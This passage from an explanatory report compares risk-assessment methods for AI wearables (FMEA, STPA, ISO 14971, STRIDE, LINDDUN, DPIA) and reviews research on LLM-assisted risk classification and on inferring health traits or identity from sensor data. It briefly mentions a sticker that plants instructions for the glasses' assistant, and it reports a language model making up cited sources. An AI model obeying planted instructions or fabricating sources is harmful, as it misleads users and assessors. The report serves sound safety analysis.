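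The last step is to explain how each case could arise and turn the explanation into a design requirement. In the bedside table case, the glasses keep recording because they can't detect that nobody is wearing them, so the maker could require a sensor that stops the recording when they are taken off. The reviewers in Nairobi saw footage that Meta's glasses had recorded in this situation.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. However, they promote the method, and their handbook doesn't give the figures. There is less evidence on using these methods for AI. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) describes a proof-of-concept trial of FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image system. The analysts found a wide range of failures and hazards without detailed information about the model, which is encouraging for a device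 maker that licenses its model from another company. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into PHASE, a guideline for AI that allows for opaque models and uncertain capabilities.

The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed liked starting from the people affected. But they thought companies would need to train staff, and some warned that control loops would misrepresent social life. These were first impressions from interviews that mostly lasted about an hour. STPA also doesn't provide likelihoods, and it can't be used to decide whether a product should exist. In Rismani and colleagues' example, FMEA or STPA could make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but wouldn't address the objection to automating the task at all. Some people object in the same way to cameras that look like ordinary glasses.

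### The medical-device standard

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), describes a process much like the usual cycle. Unlike an FMEA, the process covers normal use as well as faults. The assessor also writes down the sequence of events that could lead from a hazard to harm.

In an illustrative sequence for the watch, it fails to detect atrial fibrillation in 1,000 wearers in one year. One in 20 of them has symptoms but trusts the watch and delays seeing a doctor. One in 50 of those has a stroke during the delay, which results in one stroke a year. These proportions can be multiplied, unlike ranks. Halving the number of people who misinterpret the lack of an alert would prevent as many strokes as halving the number of missed cases, and a clearer message in the app may be cheaper than a better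 model.

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying the standard to machine learning but adds no new process. The final draft (ISO, 2026) recommends a team that includes people who understand the training data and what the data mean in clinical practice. It also advises makers to set the acceptable level of performance before they test the model, so that the results don't influence the decision.

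NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, praises the guidance's table of 15 worked examples, which link hazards such as overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data) to possible harms and safeguards. NSF's main complaint is that the guidance lists concerns but rarely explains how to measure them. The watch's maker would have to work out for itself how many people of each skin tone to test, or how far performance may drift before the model needs retraining.

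The guidance doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF calls this exclusion "leaky" because language models fit the guidance's own definition of machine learning. Even without the exclusion, neither the guidance nor ISO 14971 would cover the glasses' assistant, because "hands-free photos and answers" is not a medical purpose. If a wearer asks the assistant about a rash and gets bad advice, the harm may be medical, but the maker was never required to follow the risk process for medical devices.

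The standard is meant to protect bystanders, since it covers "other persons" as well as patients and users. However, it defines harm as damage to people's health, property or the environment, and an embarrassing video hardly fits that definition. The draft also warns that ISO's general documents on AI define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This definition suits a business, but an assessor who used it for the glasses could end up treating a stalking case mainly as bad publicity for the maker.

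### Threat modelling for security and privacy

Security specialists can use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, to look for ways to attack a product. The name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The assessor checks each data flow and data store on the map for these threats. For the invented product, the assessor would soon identify an app that poses as the maker's, someone who jams the connection so that a heart alert never reaches the phone, and a fitness app that gains access to the pictures.

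An FMEA could easily miss these hazards, but STRIDE is about attacks on the system. Khlaaf explains that security aims to protect a system from its surroundings, while safety aims to protect the surroundings from the system. A stalker who bought the glasses, logs in with the right password and presses the record button isn't attacking the system.

LINDDUN, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2011, covers privacy. *On the Privacy of Mental Health Apps* (2022) summarises its three steps: draw the data flows, check each element against a list of threats, and find a solution for each threat. *Bad Diagnosis* (2026), a study of medical apps, briefly defines the seven types of threat. The following table paraphrases those definitions and adds examples for the invented product.

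| Type of threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Combining data to learn more about someone | Pictures from ten wearers show the same commuter every morning |
| Identifying | Finding out who someone is | A picture includes a stranger's name badge |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute something to a person | A dated picture shows someone leaving a clinic |
| Detecting | Learning of a person's involvement by observation | An app notices that the watch sent an alert and infers a heart problem |
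| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing too much | The glasses send a picture with a question about the weather |
| Unawareness | Not informing people or giving them a say | A bystander never learns of a picture and can't ask for its deletion |
| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | The maker keeps pictures after the promised 30 days |

STRIDE treats it as a threat when someone can deny having done something, whereas LINDDUN treats it as a threat when they can't. A security team using STRIDE might therefore want a permanent log of every recording, but the same log could prove where a wearer or bystander was. A checklist can't determine who needs protection from whom, so the maker has to decide.

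LINDDUN can reveal harm to bystanders, but only if the assessor includes them in the data flow diagram. A typical diagram would show the wearer, the phone app and the servers, and treat the camera as the source of the data. The diagram for the glasses needs another box for the people in front of the camera, with an arrow from that box to the camera. Without it, the assessor will probably use the "unawareness" category to discuss whether the wearer read the privacy policy, and overlook whether bystanders know they are being recorded.

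The evidence that LINDDUN works is modest. *Designing Privacy-aware Internet of Things Applications* (2017) reports an evaluation in which eight people in three groups analysed an e-health system or a smart electricity grid. Three privacy experts also analysed the grid independently, to see whether the method missed anything important. Assessors cannot always use all of LINDDUN's threat categories. *Bad Diagnosis* derived only three threats from them, because some categories were irrelevant to health apps or impossible to measure at scale.

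Researchers have adapted LINDDUN for several products that resemble the glasses in some way. *SoK* (2023), a survey of privacy attacks in virtual reality, compares the attacks with an earlier version of LINDDUN's threat list. Every successful attack involved unawareness and non-compliance, because the apps exploited permissions that users had granted for something else. But the comparison covers headset wearers, who are usually indoors, and not the strangers around them. *PTMF* (2025) is a threat model for connected devices that combines LINDDUN's threats with the stages of a cyberattack. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) extends the method to generative AI, whose structure the original wasn't designed to handle. Someone assessing AI glasses would need parts of all three and would still have to add the risks to bystanders.

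### The data protection impact assessment

EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before a company handles personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The company describes what it will do with the data and why. It judges whether this is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out measures to reduce them. It consults its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, asks the people affected for their views. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before it starts.

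The data-flow map already supplies much of the description, and the DPIA adds the test of necessity. If four in ten questions, such as one about tomorrow's weather, don't need the picture that the invented glasses send with them, four million of the ten million daily pictures serve no purpose. An FMEA wouldn't show this, because the camera is working as designed, and STRIDE would lead the assessor to encrypt the four million pictures rather than stop taking them. The obvious remedy is to take a picture only when the question calls for one, although Meta's experience suggests that an assistant can misjudge this.

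A DPIA covers bystanders because the pictures contain their personal data. Consulting them is difficult, since nobody represents a group such as the passengers on a train. The maker could instead talk to groups who face particular risks from being photographed, such as teachers and people who have escaped violent partners.

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) has no scoring method of its own, and many assessors borrow a grid of likelihood and severity, along with any faults in that grid. A DPIA doesn't cover an overheating battery. It also focuses on what the company does with data, so it may barely cover what a wearer does with a video saved on a phone.

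### Limiting the assessment to defined uses

An assistant that will attempt almost any task is a problem for all these methods. Khlaaf proposes to assess AI within an operational design domain, a description, borrowed from automated driving, of the conditions in which the system should work properly. For example, a self-driving car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or a storm.

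Khlaaf describes the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as a sensor or the training data), protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. The assessor chooses an application and considers how the other headings interact. For the glasses, one entry might cover walking navigation for a blind wearer, with the camera as the route to harm. The hazard is that roadworks hide the kerb, so the assistant describes the pavement as clear and the wearer steps into traffic. An entry this specific is much more useful than "the model may be inaccurate".

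It is also a lot of work, because a general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics, which makes 323 pairs before the assessor has considered people, routes or assets. The maker of the glasses could reduce the number by having the assistant refuse tasks that nobody has assessed. Stating the intended use in the manual wouldn't have the same effect, because the wearer could still ask about the rash.

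The biggest gap is in estimating likelihood. Khlaaf's template rates each risk by combining its severity and frequency. The sample entry, a skin cancer classifier that works poorly on non-white skin, is rated 2B, meaning critical and probable. But Khlaaf treats estimating frequency as an open problem outside the paper's scope, so assessors who use the template must find their own method for it.

Khlaaf also separates risk assessment from risk management, the continuous process by which an organisation handles all its risks. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST released in 2023, is mostly about risk management. It is voluntary and has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Applying them to the glasses, the maker would decide who can stop a release, describe where people will use the product and whom it affects, choose tests, and act on the results.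 These steps are sensible, but the maker would still have to decide for itself whether a covered light is worse than a hot battery.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, benefits as well as harms, and when to repeat the assessment. It suits the glasses better than ISO 14971 because it includes bystanders from the start and isn't limited to medical harm. But both standards leave the maker to decide how much harm is acceptable.

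### Whether AI needs methods of its own

Some experts think this adaptation can go too far. Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) reports the advice that Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two colleagues gave NIST before it wrote its framework. They recommended a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend the risks of other technology unless someone shows otherwise. Biased credit scores, for instance, existed long before lenders used AI. Grotto also argued that a separate process for AI would make little sense because AI will be part of older systems, but NIST still published a separate framework.

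The invented product is a reasonable test of the presumption, since it contains both familiar hardware and newer AI.

| Hazard | Older equivalent | Do older methods cope? |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating battery | Any device with a similar battery | Yes, FMEA does |
| Thief reads data on a stolen phone | Stolen laptops | Yes, STRIDE does |
| Watch misses a heart disorder | Imperfect medical tests | Mostly, with ISO 14971 and its new guidance |
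| Wearer secretly films someone | Hidden cameras | Partly, since FMEA and STRIDE are a poor fit but STPA and LINDDUN can help |
| Sticker gives the assistant instructions | Malicious code on a web page | Partly, since STRIDE can flag the attack but no patch fully removes the weakness |
| Cloud update changes the assistant's answers | Faulty software updates | Partly, since nobody can list every answer that might change |
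| Assistant gives advice on a task that nobody assessed | A tool used for the wrong job | Poorly, because the range of possible jobs is almost unlimited |

The middle column supports the presumption, since every hazard has a recognisable precedent. This is a good reason to start with existing methods and to be suspicious of an AI checklist that omits the battery. Secret filming may be the most serious problem with the glasses, and it isn't mainly an AI problem.

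The last column supports it less. Grotto and colleagues conceded that AI would bring some new challenges and wanted to begin by finding the gaps in existing frameworks. One gap was already clear in 2021. In ordinary cybersecurity, people catalogue a flaw, rate its severity and install a patch, but a weakness in a model may be part of how the model learned its task, as with the sticker at the bus stop.

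Most of the rows that rebut the presumption concern the assistant rather than the watch. A maker could therefore reasonably apply ISO 14971 to the watch almost unchanged, and FMEA to the battery and other hardware. The glasses as a whole would need STPA and a version of LINDDUN that includes bystanders, and the assistant would need Khlaaf's operating domain as well. All of these methods depend on a list of what people will do with the product, which someone still has to write for a general-purpose assistant.

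## Listing uses and sorting them by risk with a language model

A language model can draft a list of uses in minutes. The list has to be long, because the risk of a wearable depends on who is using it and why. If the invented watch wrongly alerts its wearer to an irregular pulse, the wearer may sleep badly that night. If a bus company gives the same watch to its drivers and suspends anyone who gets an alert, a driver can lose their job over a false alarm.

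In 2024, Constantinides and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs had OpenAI's GPT-4 list 138 uses of AI in mobile and wearable devices and rate their risk under the AI Act, an EU law with stricter rules for riskier uses. Uses of mobile cameras fell into all three of the study's risk classes. GPT-4 rated improving someone's photography as low risk, monitoring crowds as high risk, and enhancing surveillance in public spaces as unacceptable, which means the law would ban it.

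### Describing a use in five parts

A description like "smart glasses with an assistant" is too vague to rate, so Constantinides and colleagues describe each use in five parts, which an earlier study identified as necessary for an assessment under the AI Act. The domain is the sector, such as health. The purpose is the goal, and the capability is what the technology does to achieve it. The AI user is whoever operates the system, and the AI subject is whoever it affects. If a therapist uses a stress-tracking watch to improve a patient's well-being, the therapist is the user and the patient is the subject.

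Here are two descriptions for the invented glasses:

| Part | Benign use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Accessibility | Personal relationships |
| Purpose | Shopping without help | Finding out where a former partner lives |
| Capability | Reading aloud the text in a picture | Reading aloud the text in a picture |
| AI user | Blind wearer | Wearer |
| AI subject | The same blind wearer | The former partner |

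In the first case, the wearer asks for the price of a tin of tomatoes, and in the second, for the names beside the doorbells of a block of flats. The glasses use the same sensors and do the same thing in both, so an assessor couldn't tell which use is dangerous from a description of the technology alone. The maker could prevent the harmful use by removing the feature, but blind wearers would lose it too.

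Like a typical data flow diagram, the format can leave out bystanders, because it has only one field for the AI subject. For the shopping trip, most people would write "the wearer", although the picture of the tomatoes may also show a child by the shelf. An assessor could add a sixth field for bystanders, which would rarely be empty for camera glasses.

### Three prompts

The first of the study's three prompts generates the uses. It tells GPT-4 to act as a senior specialist in mobile and wearable systems, lists common sensors and where people wear them, defines the five parts and asks for three uses in each of 46 domains. Eight of the domains are areas that the AI Act lists as high risk, and the researchers inferred another 32 from the rest of the Act. The paper doesn't explain where the remaining six came from.

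Two authors then reviewed the 138 uses. They considered all of them correct and thought 128 already existed, nine were at the prototype stage and one was unlikely. Their review could catch nonsensical uses but not important ones missing from the list.

The second prompt is used to have GPT-4 rate the risk in steps. It includes articles from the AI Act and the annex on high-risk systems. The model first writes a short description of the system, then rates it as unacceptable, high or low risk, and then justifies the rating and names the relevant article. A lawyer can check this kind of answer much faster than a rating without reasons.

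The third prompt covers benefits. GPT-4 decides which of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals each use would support, such as good health or reduced inequalities, and explains why.

The final list has 80 high-risk uses, 57 low-risk ones and one unacceptable one. Many of the low-risk uses have little to do with consumer gadgets. They include soil sensors and GPS collars for cattle, which collect data about fields and animals rather than people. The high-risk uses tend to involve sensitive data, vulnerable people or automated decisions that influence behaviour. Many of them could also bring large benefits for health, safety or equality, so the researchers didn't want developers to reject them just because they were labelled high-risk.

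GPT-4 suggested four uses for smart glasses. Immersive storytelling is low risk. Helping disabled people is high risk, the same class as the two military uses, battlefield awareness and communication in joint operations.

### How often the model was right

The researchers compared GPT-4's answers with their own and with those of nine people in legal jobs, recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each of the nine judged 46 uses, so that three of them judged each use.

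| Comparison | Risk class | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed with the two authors | 85% | 61% |
| All three crowdworkers agreed with each other | 48% | 11% |
| Model agreed with the crowdworkers' combined answer | 92.75% | 37.89% |

In every disagreement the paper reports, GPT-4 rated a use as low risk while the authors considered it high risk. These uses concerned vulnerable groups, personalisation, government and democracy, or critical infrastructure. An outside expert on the AI Act agreed with the authors.

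Fifteen per cent of 138 is about 21 uses. The paper doesn't state whether the total of 80 high-risk uses includes the corrections, but it probably does, because the final list gives a high rating to the kinds of use that GPT-4 had missed. If so, GPT-4 originally found about 59 of the 80 and missed about 21, or roughly a quarter. If the 80 excludes the corrections, the true total is about 101 and GPT-4 missed about a fifth.

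Rating a use too low matters more than rating it too high, because a low rating usually ends the discussion. On the first assumption, GPT-4 rated about 78 uses as low risk and was wrong about 21 of them, but all its high ratings were correct. A team with limited time should therefore have checked the low ratings first, although the high ones look more urgent.

The crowdworkers' 92.75% agreement with GPT-4 is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. The survey showed them GPT-4's rating and justification and asked whether they agreed, which makes it easy to go along with a plausible answer. A majority disagreed with GPT-4 on only ten uses, about half as many as the authors did. If the survey showed GPT-4's original ratings, at least 11 of the errors that the authors found were missed by most of the crowdworkers who judged them.

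As a safeguard, the researchers added a social scoring system based on facial recognition, deliberately labelled it low risk and excluded anyone who didn't correct the label. But the AI Act bans social scoring, so this tested whether people were paying attention rather than whether they could judge a difficult case. A better design would ask people for their own rating before showing them the model's.

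Even though the three crowdworkers saw the same suggested answer, all three agreed on fewer than half of the uses. They tended to agree about familiar uses, such as mobile payments, and to disagree about new technology or the tracking of children and elderly people. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, and people with legal jobs couldn't agree on one for many of the uses that an assessor most needs help with.

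The results for benefits are worse, partly because one use can support several goals and the researchers counted every goal that any of the three crowdworkers had chosen. Some answers are also odd, such as the entry in the final list that links GPS surveillance for counter-terrorism to reducing inequalities. Even a correct answer wouldn't help much with a product decision, since "supports good health" is equally true of a watch that prevents one stroke a year and one that prevents a thousand.

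### What the risk classes mean

The study's figure of 58% high-risk uses depends on its list of domains, so it does not show that 58% of AI uses in wearables are high risk. Military, migration and health uses each get three entries, regardless of how many people use them.

The ratings also rest on draft amendments to the AI Act, so 58% isn't the share under the enacted law. For example, the study rates music and video recommendations through earbuds as high risk because of an amendment about recommending user-posted content. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) summarises the enacted Act's high-risk areas, which include employment, education and law enforcement but not music recommendation. Even the uses in the Act's high-risk annex are only initially high risk (*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026), so the details of a product can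 change its class.

Using legal classes to measure danger has a more basic problem. Reading doorbells to find a former partner doesn't belong to any of those high-risk areas, so a model could apply the law correctly and still rate it below the blind wearer's shopping trip. The maker can use the class to judge how much regulation to expect, but an assessor still has to work out how badly someone could get hurt.

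The question didn't arise in this study because the list includes nothing like the doorbell use. Nearly all of the 138 uses are goals that could appear in a brochure or a government tender, such as "improving", "enhancing" or "facilitating" something. GPT-4 was prompted for the devices' possible purposes, so an assessor who wants a list of abuses has to ask for one.

### The checklist

Constantinides and colleagues turned their findings into a five-section checklist for developers, researchers, and people deciding whether to use a device. The example below applies it to the blind wearer's shopping trip, with illustrative answers.

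| Section | What to write down | Answer for the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The five-part description | A blind wearer shops without help by having the assistant read labels and prices aloud |
| Data | What the system collects and how sensitive it is | A picture and a voice recording for each question, which may show strangers' faces, a bank card or the wearer's medicines |
| Risks | Effects on vulnerable people, automated decisions that influence behaviour, other harm | The assistant misses "contains nuts" on a label and the wearer has an allergic reaction; a reviewer sees the bank card |
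| Mitigations | Measures against each risk and to protect the data | The assistant reads allergy warnings word for word and says when a label is blurred; the phone crops the picture to the label before sending it |
| Compliance | Current and upcoming laws, checks and regular audits | A data protection impact assessment; the AI Act class, with the reason and date; a yearly test with blind wearers |

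Like Khlaaf's template, the checklist works best with one form for each use, because nobody filling in a single form for the whole assistant would think of the risk from nuts. The first section also affects all the others. If it describes a blind wearer, the assessor will look for mistakes that a sighted wearer could catch by reading the label but a blind wearer could not.

In a second form, for the doorbell use, the mitigations section would be almost empty, because the glasses can't detect why someone wants to know a name. The maker could have the assistant refuse to read doorbells, but then a blind visitor couldn't find the right bell. Filling in the form is still useful, since it gives the maker a specific problem to discuss before the product goes on sale.

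The researchers present the checklist as a starting point and don't claim it is exhaustive. An assessor would still need another method to estimate how likely each harm is.

### Later tools

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its 85% result and particular blind spots are mainly of historical interest. Later research is more useful for deciding how to use a current model. The Nokia group alone has produced several related tools. *ExploreGen* (2024) also lists and classifies uses of a technology, but adds a quotation from the AI Act to the reasoning where one applies. *RiskRAG* (2025) is for reporting the risks of AI models, and *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) presents the results of an assessment to the public and specialists.

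Davvetas and colleagues tested classification under the enacted Act. They used one language model to write 339 scenarios, each designed to fit a particular risk level, and a smaller model to classify them after looking up relevant articles. The smaller model correctly classified 88% of the 86 high-risk scenarios, missing about ten, but only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios. It rated most of the other minimal-risk scenarios one level too high.

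This is a safer kind of mistake than GPT-4's, although it would create unnecessary paperwork. But a scenario written to fit a category is probably easier to classify than a real product whose maker would prefer a lower-risk category. The researchers also acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the scenarios. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) instead tests how well a language model judges whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

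#### Looking for evidence

A model's justification can sound convincing without being true. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making the model search for evidence. The system takes a description of a use and a type of risk, such as unfair discrimination, and splits the claim that the use carries that risk into smaller claims. It then searches the web for sources that support or contradict each one. It produces a "risk card" with links that an assessor can follow.

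The researchers tested LITMUS on 200 cases based on real AI incidents and 120 invented cases in which the risk shouldn't apply. It achieved an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 would mean finding every real risk and raising no false alarms. An ordinary language model did about as well when the prompt stated that the risk applied. When the prompt stated that it didn't, the ordinary model raised false alarms in 55 of the 120 invented cases, compared with 11 for LITMUS. The ordinary model also made up many of its sources. Only about a third of the 75 citations the researchers checked had the title of a real publication.

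Tirupathi and colleagues' results suggest that LITMUS is sensitive to wording, although they conclude that it isn't. When they changed the prompt from "is a risk" to "is not a risk", the number of real risks that LITMUS missed rose from 4 to 23. At least 41 of its 320 verdicts changed, compared with at least 24 for the ordinary model. An assessor should therefore ask about each risk in both forms and look more closely when the answers differ.

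Searching for evidence can also mislead. One test case was based on the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying division after inaccurate price predictions. LITMUS found research on models that predict house prices accurately and ruled out poor performance as a risk. It also treats a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence against it. This is a serious limitation for new kinds of device. The card for the glasses, for example, might leave out a risk only because nobody has written about it yet.

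#### Helping people think of risks

Other researchers have tested whether a model helps people write a better assessment themselves. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 24 people who develop consumer AI products, none of them privacy experts, write privacy impact assessments. Half used a template and half used a version with suggestions from GPT-4.1. Both versions asked about unintended uses and who might exploit the product, a question missing from the Nokia prompt. A participant in an earlier trial had admitted disliking the assumption that users would do something bad.

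Thirteen privacy experts then rated the assessments without knowing which version had produced them. On a six-point scale, the risks from the version with a model scored 5.09 for relevance, and those from the template scored 4.06. The model version's plans for dealing with the risks scored 4.37 for effectiveness, and the template's scored 3.35. The participants themselves found both versions about equally useful, so a team probably can't tell from experience whether a model is improving its work.

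Each participant chose only three risks, however, and the experts rated only those, so a tool could score well in this study and still miss the most serious risk. Some participants also worried that the suggestions would bias them or that less experienced colleagues would accept them all, and one deliberately thought of risks before looking at the model's.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys, with or without help from GPT-4.1. For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas about benefits, risks and safeguards, and independent raters scored these ideas higher on most measures. For the kidney system, teams with AI also produced more ideas, but the quality was mostly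 no better.

This suggests that a model may be more helpful for the glasses' assistant than for the watch's heart alerts, where the assessor needs someone who knows how patients react to them. The risks people identified themselves were also more often about society and the long term, while the model mostly suggested ways the AI could malfunction. A team that relied on the model might get a thorough list of ways the glasses could misread labels, but little about how people are affected when everyone on a street wears a camera.

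Govers and colleagues recommend that a model give only hints while people are coming up with ideas, then help group and refine them. When an early version of their tool added its own suggestions automatically, participants found this intrusive and patronising. They liked having the model sort their notes. Many turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time, but one participant noticed that the team became less critical of its answers under time pressure. A team assessing the glasses should therefore write its own list of uses first and bring in the model while there is still time to check what it adds.

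## Working out what continuous sensor data reveals about the wearer

A list of uses covers what somebody wants the product to do, but sensor data can also reveal things nobody set out to learn. The invented watch records arm movement only so it can check the pulse when the arm is still. With the right model, someone could use the same recording to estimate whether the wearer smokes or has Parkinson's disease, neither of which appears in the data-flow map.

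### From arm movement to a diagnosis

Sensor inference usually starts by reducing a raw signal to features, which are numbers that summarise it, such as the time between heartbeats, the length of each eye movement or the pitch of a voice. A model then uses the features to make a prediction. Engineers used to choose most features by hand. Newer systems often use a foundation model, which learns its own features from a huge amount of data and can support many predictions.

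*Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model called Sensori. The model takes in a day of wrist movement, recorded as 864,000 readings in each of three directions. It condenses these readings into one set of numbers per minute, then one per five minutes, and finally 768 numbers for the whole day, known as an embedding. Sensori was trained to fill in hidden parts of a day and to produce similar embeddings for different days from the same person. This training required no other information about the people.

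The researchers fitted a simple formula that links embeddings to sex, age and habits, using participants for whom they knew these facts. They then applied the formula to other people. It can therefore produce a prediction about smoking for a wearer who has never told anyone whether they smoke, because thousands of others answered that question.

The study used recordings from 122,640 people in Britain, China and the United States. It scored many predictions by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has some trait than to a random person who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Sensori's AUROC for sex was 0.996 in the British test group and at least 0.969 in the other three test groups. A formula that used only the average and spread of the movement scored between 0.536 and 0.635, so nearly all the information about sex was in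 the pattern of movement.

Sensori also predicted existing disease better than basic facts such as age, weight and smoking did for 52 of 102 conditions. The largest gains included multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia. For 26 of 87 conditions, among them depression and alcohol problems, it improved predictions of who would be diagnosed in the next six years, though some of those people may already have been ill without knowing it. The disease results come only from UK Biobank, a British health study that used research-grade sensors and whose volunteers tend to be healthier than average.

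### Why "ordinary" data is not a safe category

Many assessments go wrong by sorting data into sensitive kinds, such as a heart trace, and ordinary kinds, such as a step count. *Beyond Sensor Data*, a study from Apple by Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), shows why this fails. They trained a model on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 volunteers. Its input was a week of hourly figures for 27 everyday measures, such as steps, walking speed and resting heart rate, rather than raw signals. They compared it with a model of the raw signal from the optical pulse sensor, and with simple averages combined with age, sex and body mass index. The table gives the AUROC for four of their 57 tasks.

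| Prediction | Simple averages | Everyday measures | Raw pulse signal | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Injury | 0.608 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.688 |
| Diabetes | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 |

The everyday measures revealed pregnancy almost as well as the raw pulse signal, and combining the two was clearly better than using either alone. An assessor who judges each stream separately would therefore underestimate the risk. For diabetes, though, adding the everyday measures to the pulse signal made no difference.

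A model with an AUROC of 0.921 can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 2% of the invented watch's million wearers are pregnant, and that a model detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 12% of everyone else. It would flag 16,000 pregnant wearers and 117,600 others, so only about one flag in eight would be right. That might be accurate enough for a shop that wants to advertise prams. But an employer who quietly stopped promoting flagged staff would harm mostly people who aren't pregnant, so a weak inference can still be harmful.

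Google's model, SensorFM, extends this to mental health and lifestyle. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues trained it on data from five million people and tested it on 35 tasks (*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, 2026). It beat models with hand-chosen features on 34. With the same training data, the largest version scored on average 0.09 higher than the smallest on yes-or-no predictions. The researchers also had language models write and test the code for individual predictions, in more than 30,000 experiments. Adding an inference used to take an expert's time, but the time required is falling quickly.

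### Old recordings and new models

Stored data can become more revealing even if nobody adds to it. The UK Biobank participants wore their sensors between 2013 and 2015. An assessor at the time could reasonably have written that the recordings showed activity and sleep. In 2026, Sensori found signs of psychiatric illness in the same recordings, and anyone can download the trained model.

A storage period based on what today's models can do is therefore likely to be too long. Deletion is the one safeguard that also works against models nobody has built yet. The invented watch keeps arm movement data in memory for only a day, but a single day of data was enough for Sensori to reach an AUROC of 0.995 in predicting sex. The movement data is needed only to tell whether the arm is still at the moment of a pulse check, so the maker could delete it a minute later without losing anything.

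### Recognising a person by their walk

Wearable sensor data can identify the wearer even without a name attached, though makers often say that they remove names before sharing data. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense*, a review by Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023) in *The Lancet Digital Health*, collected 72 studies of recognising people from wearable signals. Most of the studies that reported a rate of correct identification found one between 86% and 100%, and they needed recordings of one second to five minutes. In one study, data from 50 seconds of toothbrushing identified people in a group of 51 with 96% accuracy.

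All but four of the studies had fewer than 100 participants, so it was unclear whether the results would hold in larger groups. Chikwetu and colleagues also point out that matching two recordings doesn't reveal who someone is. An attacker needs a second recording with a name attached, which a company may well have for its own customers.

Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, tested a much larger group, using recordings of everyday life from a US health survey. They first had to find the parts where people were walking. They then trained a model to recognise each person and tested it separately on moments from the same period as the training data and on a later day.

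| People and length of walking data | Correct, same period | Correct, later day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 3 minutes | 78% | 28% |
| 100 people, 30 minutes | 97% | 59% |
| More than 10,000 people, 3 minutes, best method | 41% | 5.2% |

In the study's headline result, which is for the same period, the right person was in the top 1% of matches 96% of the time, but the top 1% of 13,367 people is still more than 130 people. The later day is a better guide to real use. On that day, the method usually failed in a large group, although its 5.2% success rate was more than 500 times better than chance. Success with heart traces also falls as the group grows. *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* reports success rates of 96.3% among 100 recordings, 87.5% among 1,000 and 40% among 20,000.

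It would be hard to pick one wearer out of a million using data from a short walk. But a bus company with 100 drivers and half an hour of walking data from each might identify most of them in a supposedly anonymous file. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* notes that the data-sharing policy of the US National Institutes of Health doesn't explain how to assess the risk of re-identification from high-frequency sensor data.

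Some products are designed to recognise people, for example to unlock a device. They store a template, an embedding meant to capture only identity. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested whether templates from 11 recognition models also reveal gender. The highest accuracy across models and datasets was 94.8% for voice, 77.8% for gaze, 70.4% for walking and 69.1% for typing, where guessing would give 50%. Storing only templates therefore does not fully protect users' privacy.

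### What a glance reveals

The invented glasses have no eye tracker, but the maker might want one so that the assistant knows what the wearer is looking at. *Reading Recognition in the Wild* (Yang, Alam and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta's research laboratory, tested whether glasses can detect when the wearer is reading. The team used research glasses to collect about 100 hours of recordings from 111 people. To make the test harder, some recordings included text that was in view but that the wearer wasn't reading.

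A model using two seconds of eye-movement data alone detected whether the wearer was reading with 82.3% accuracy. A model using only the part of the camera image around the point of gaze, about 0.2% of the full picture, achieved 82.2%. Combining both inputs with head movement raised the accuracy to 86.9%. The combined model was much worse at some tasks, such as recognising that people were reading while they wrote or typed (55.5%).

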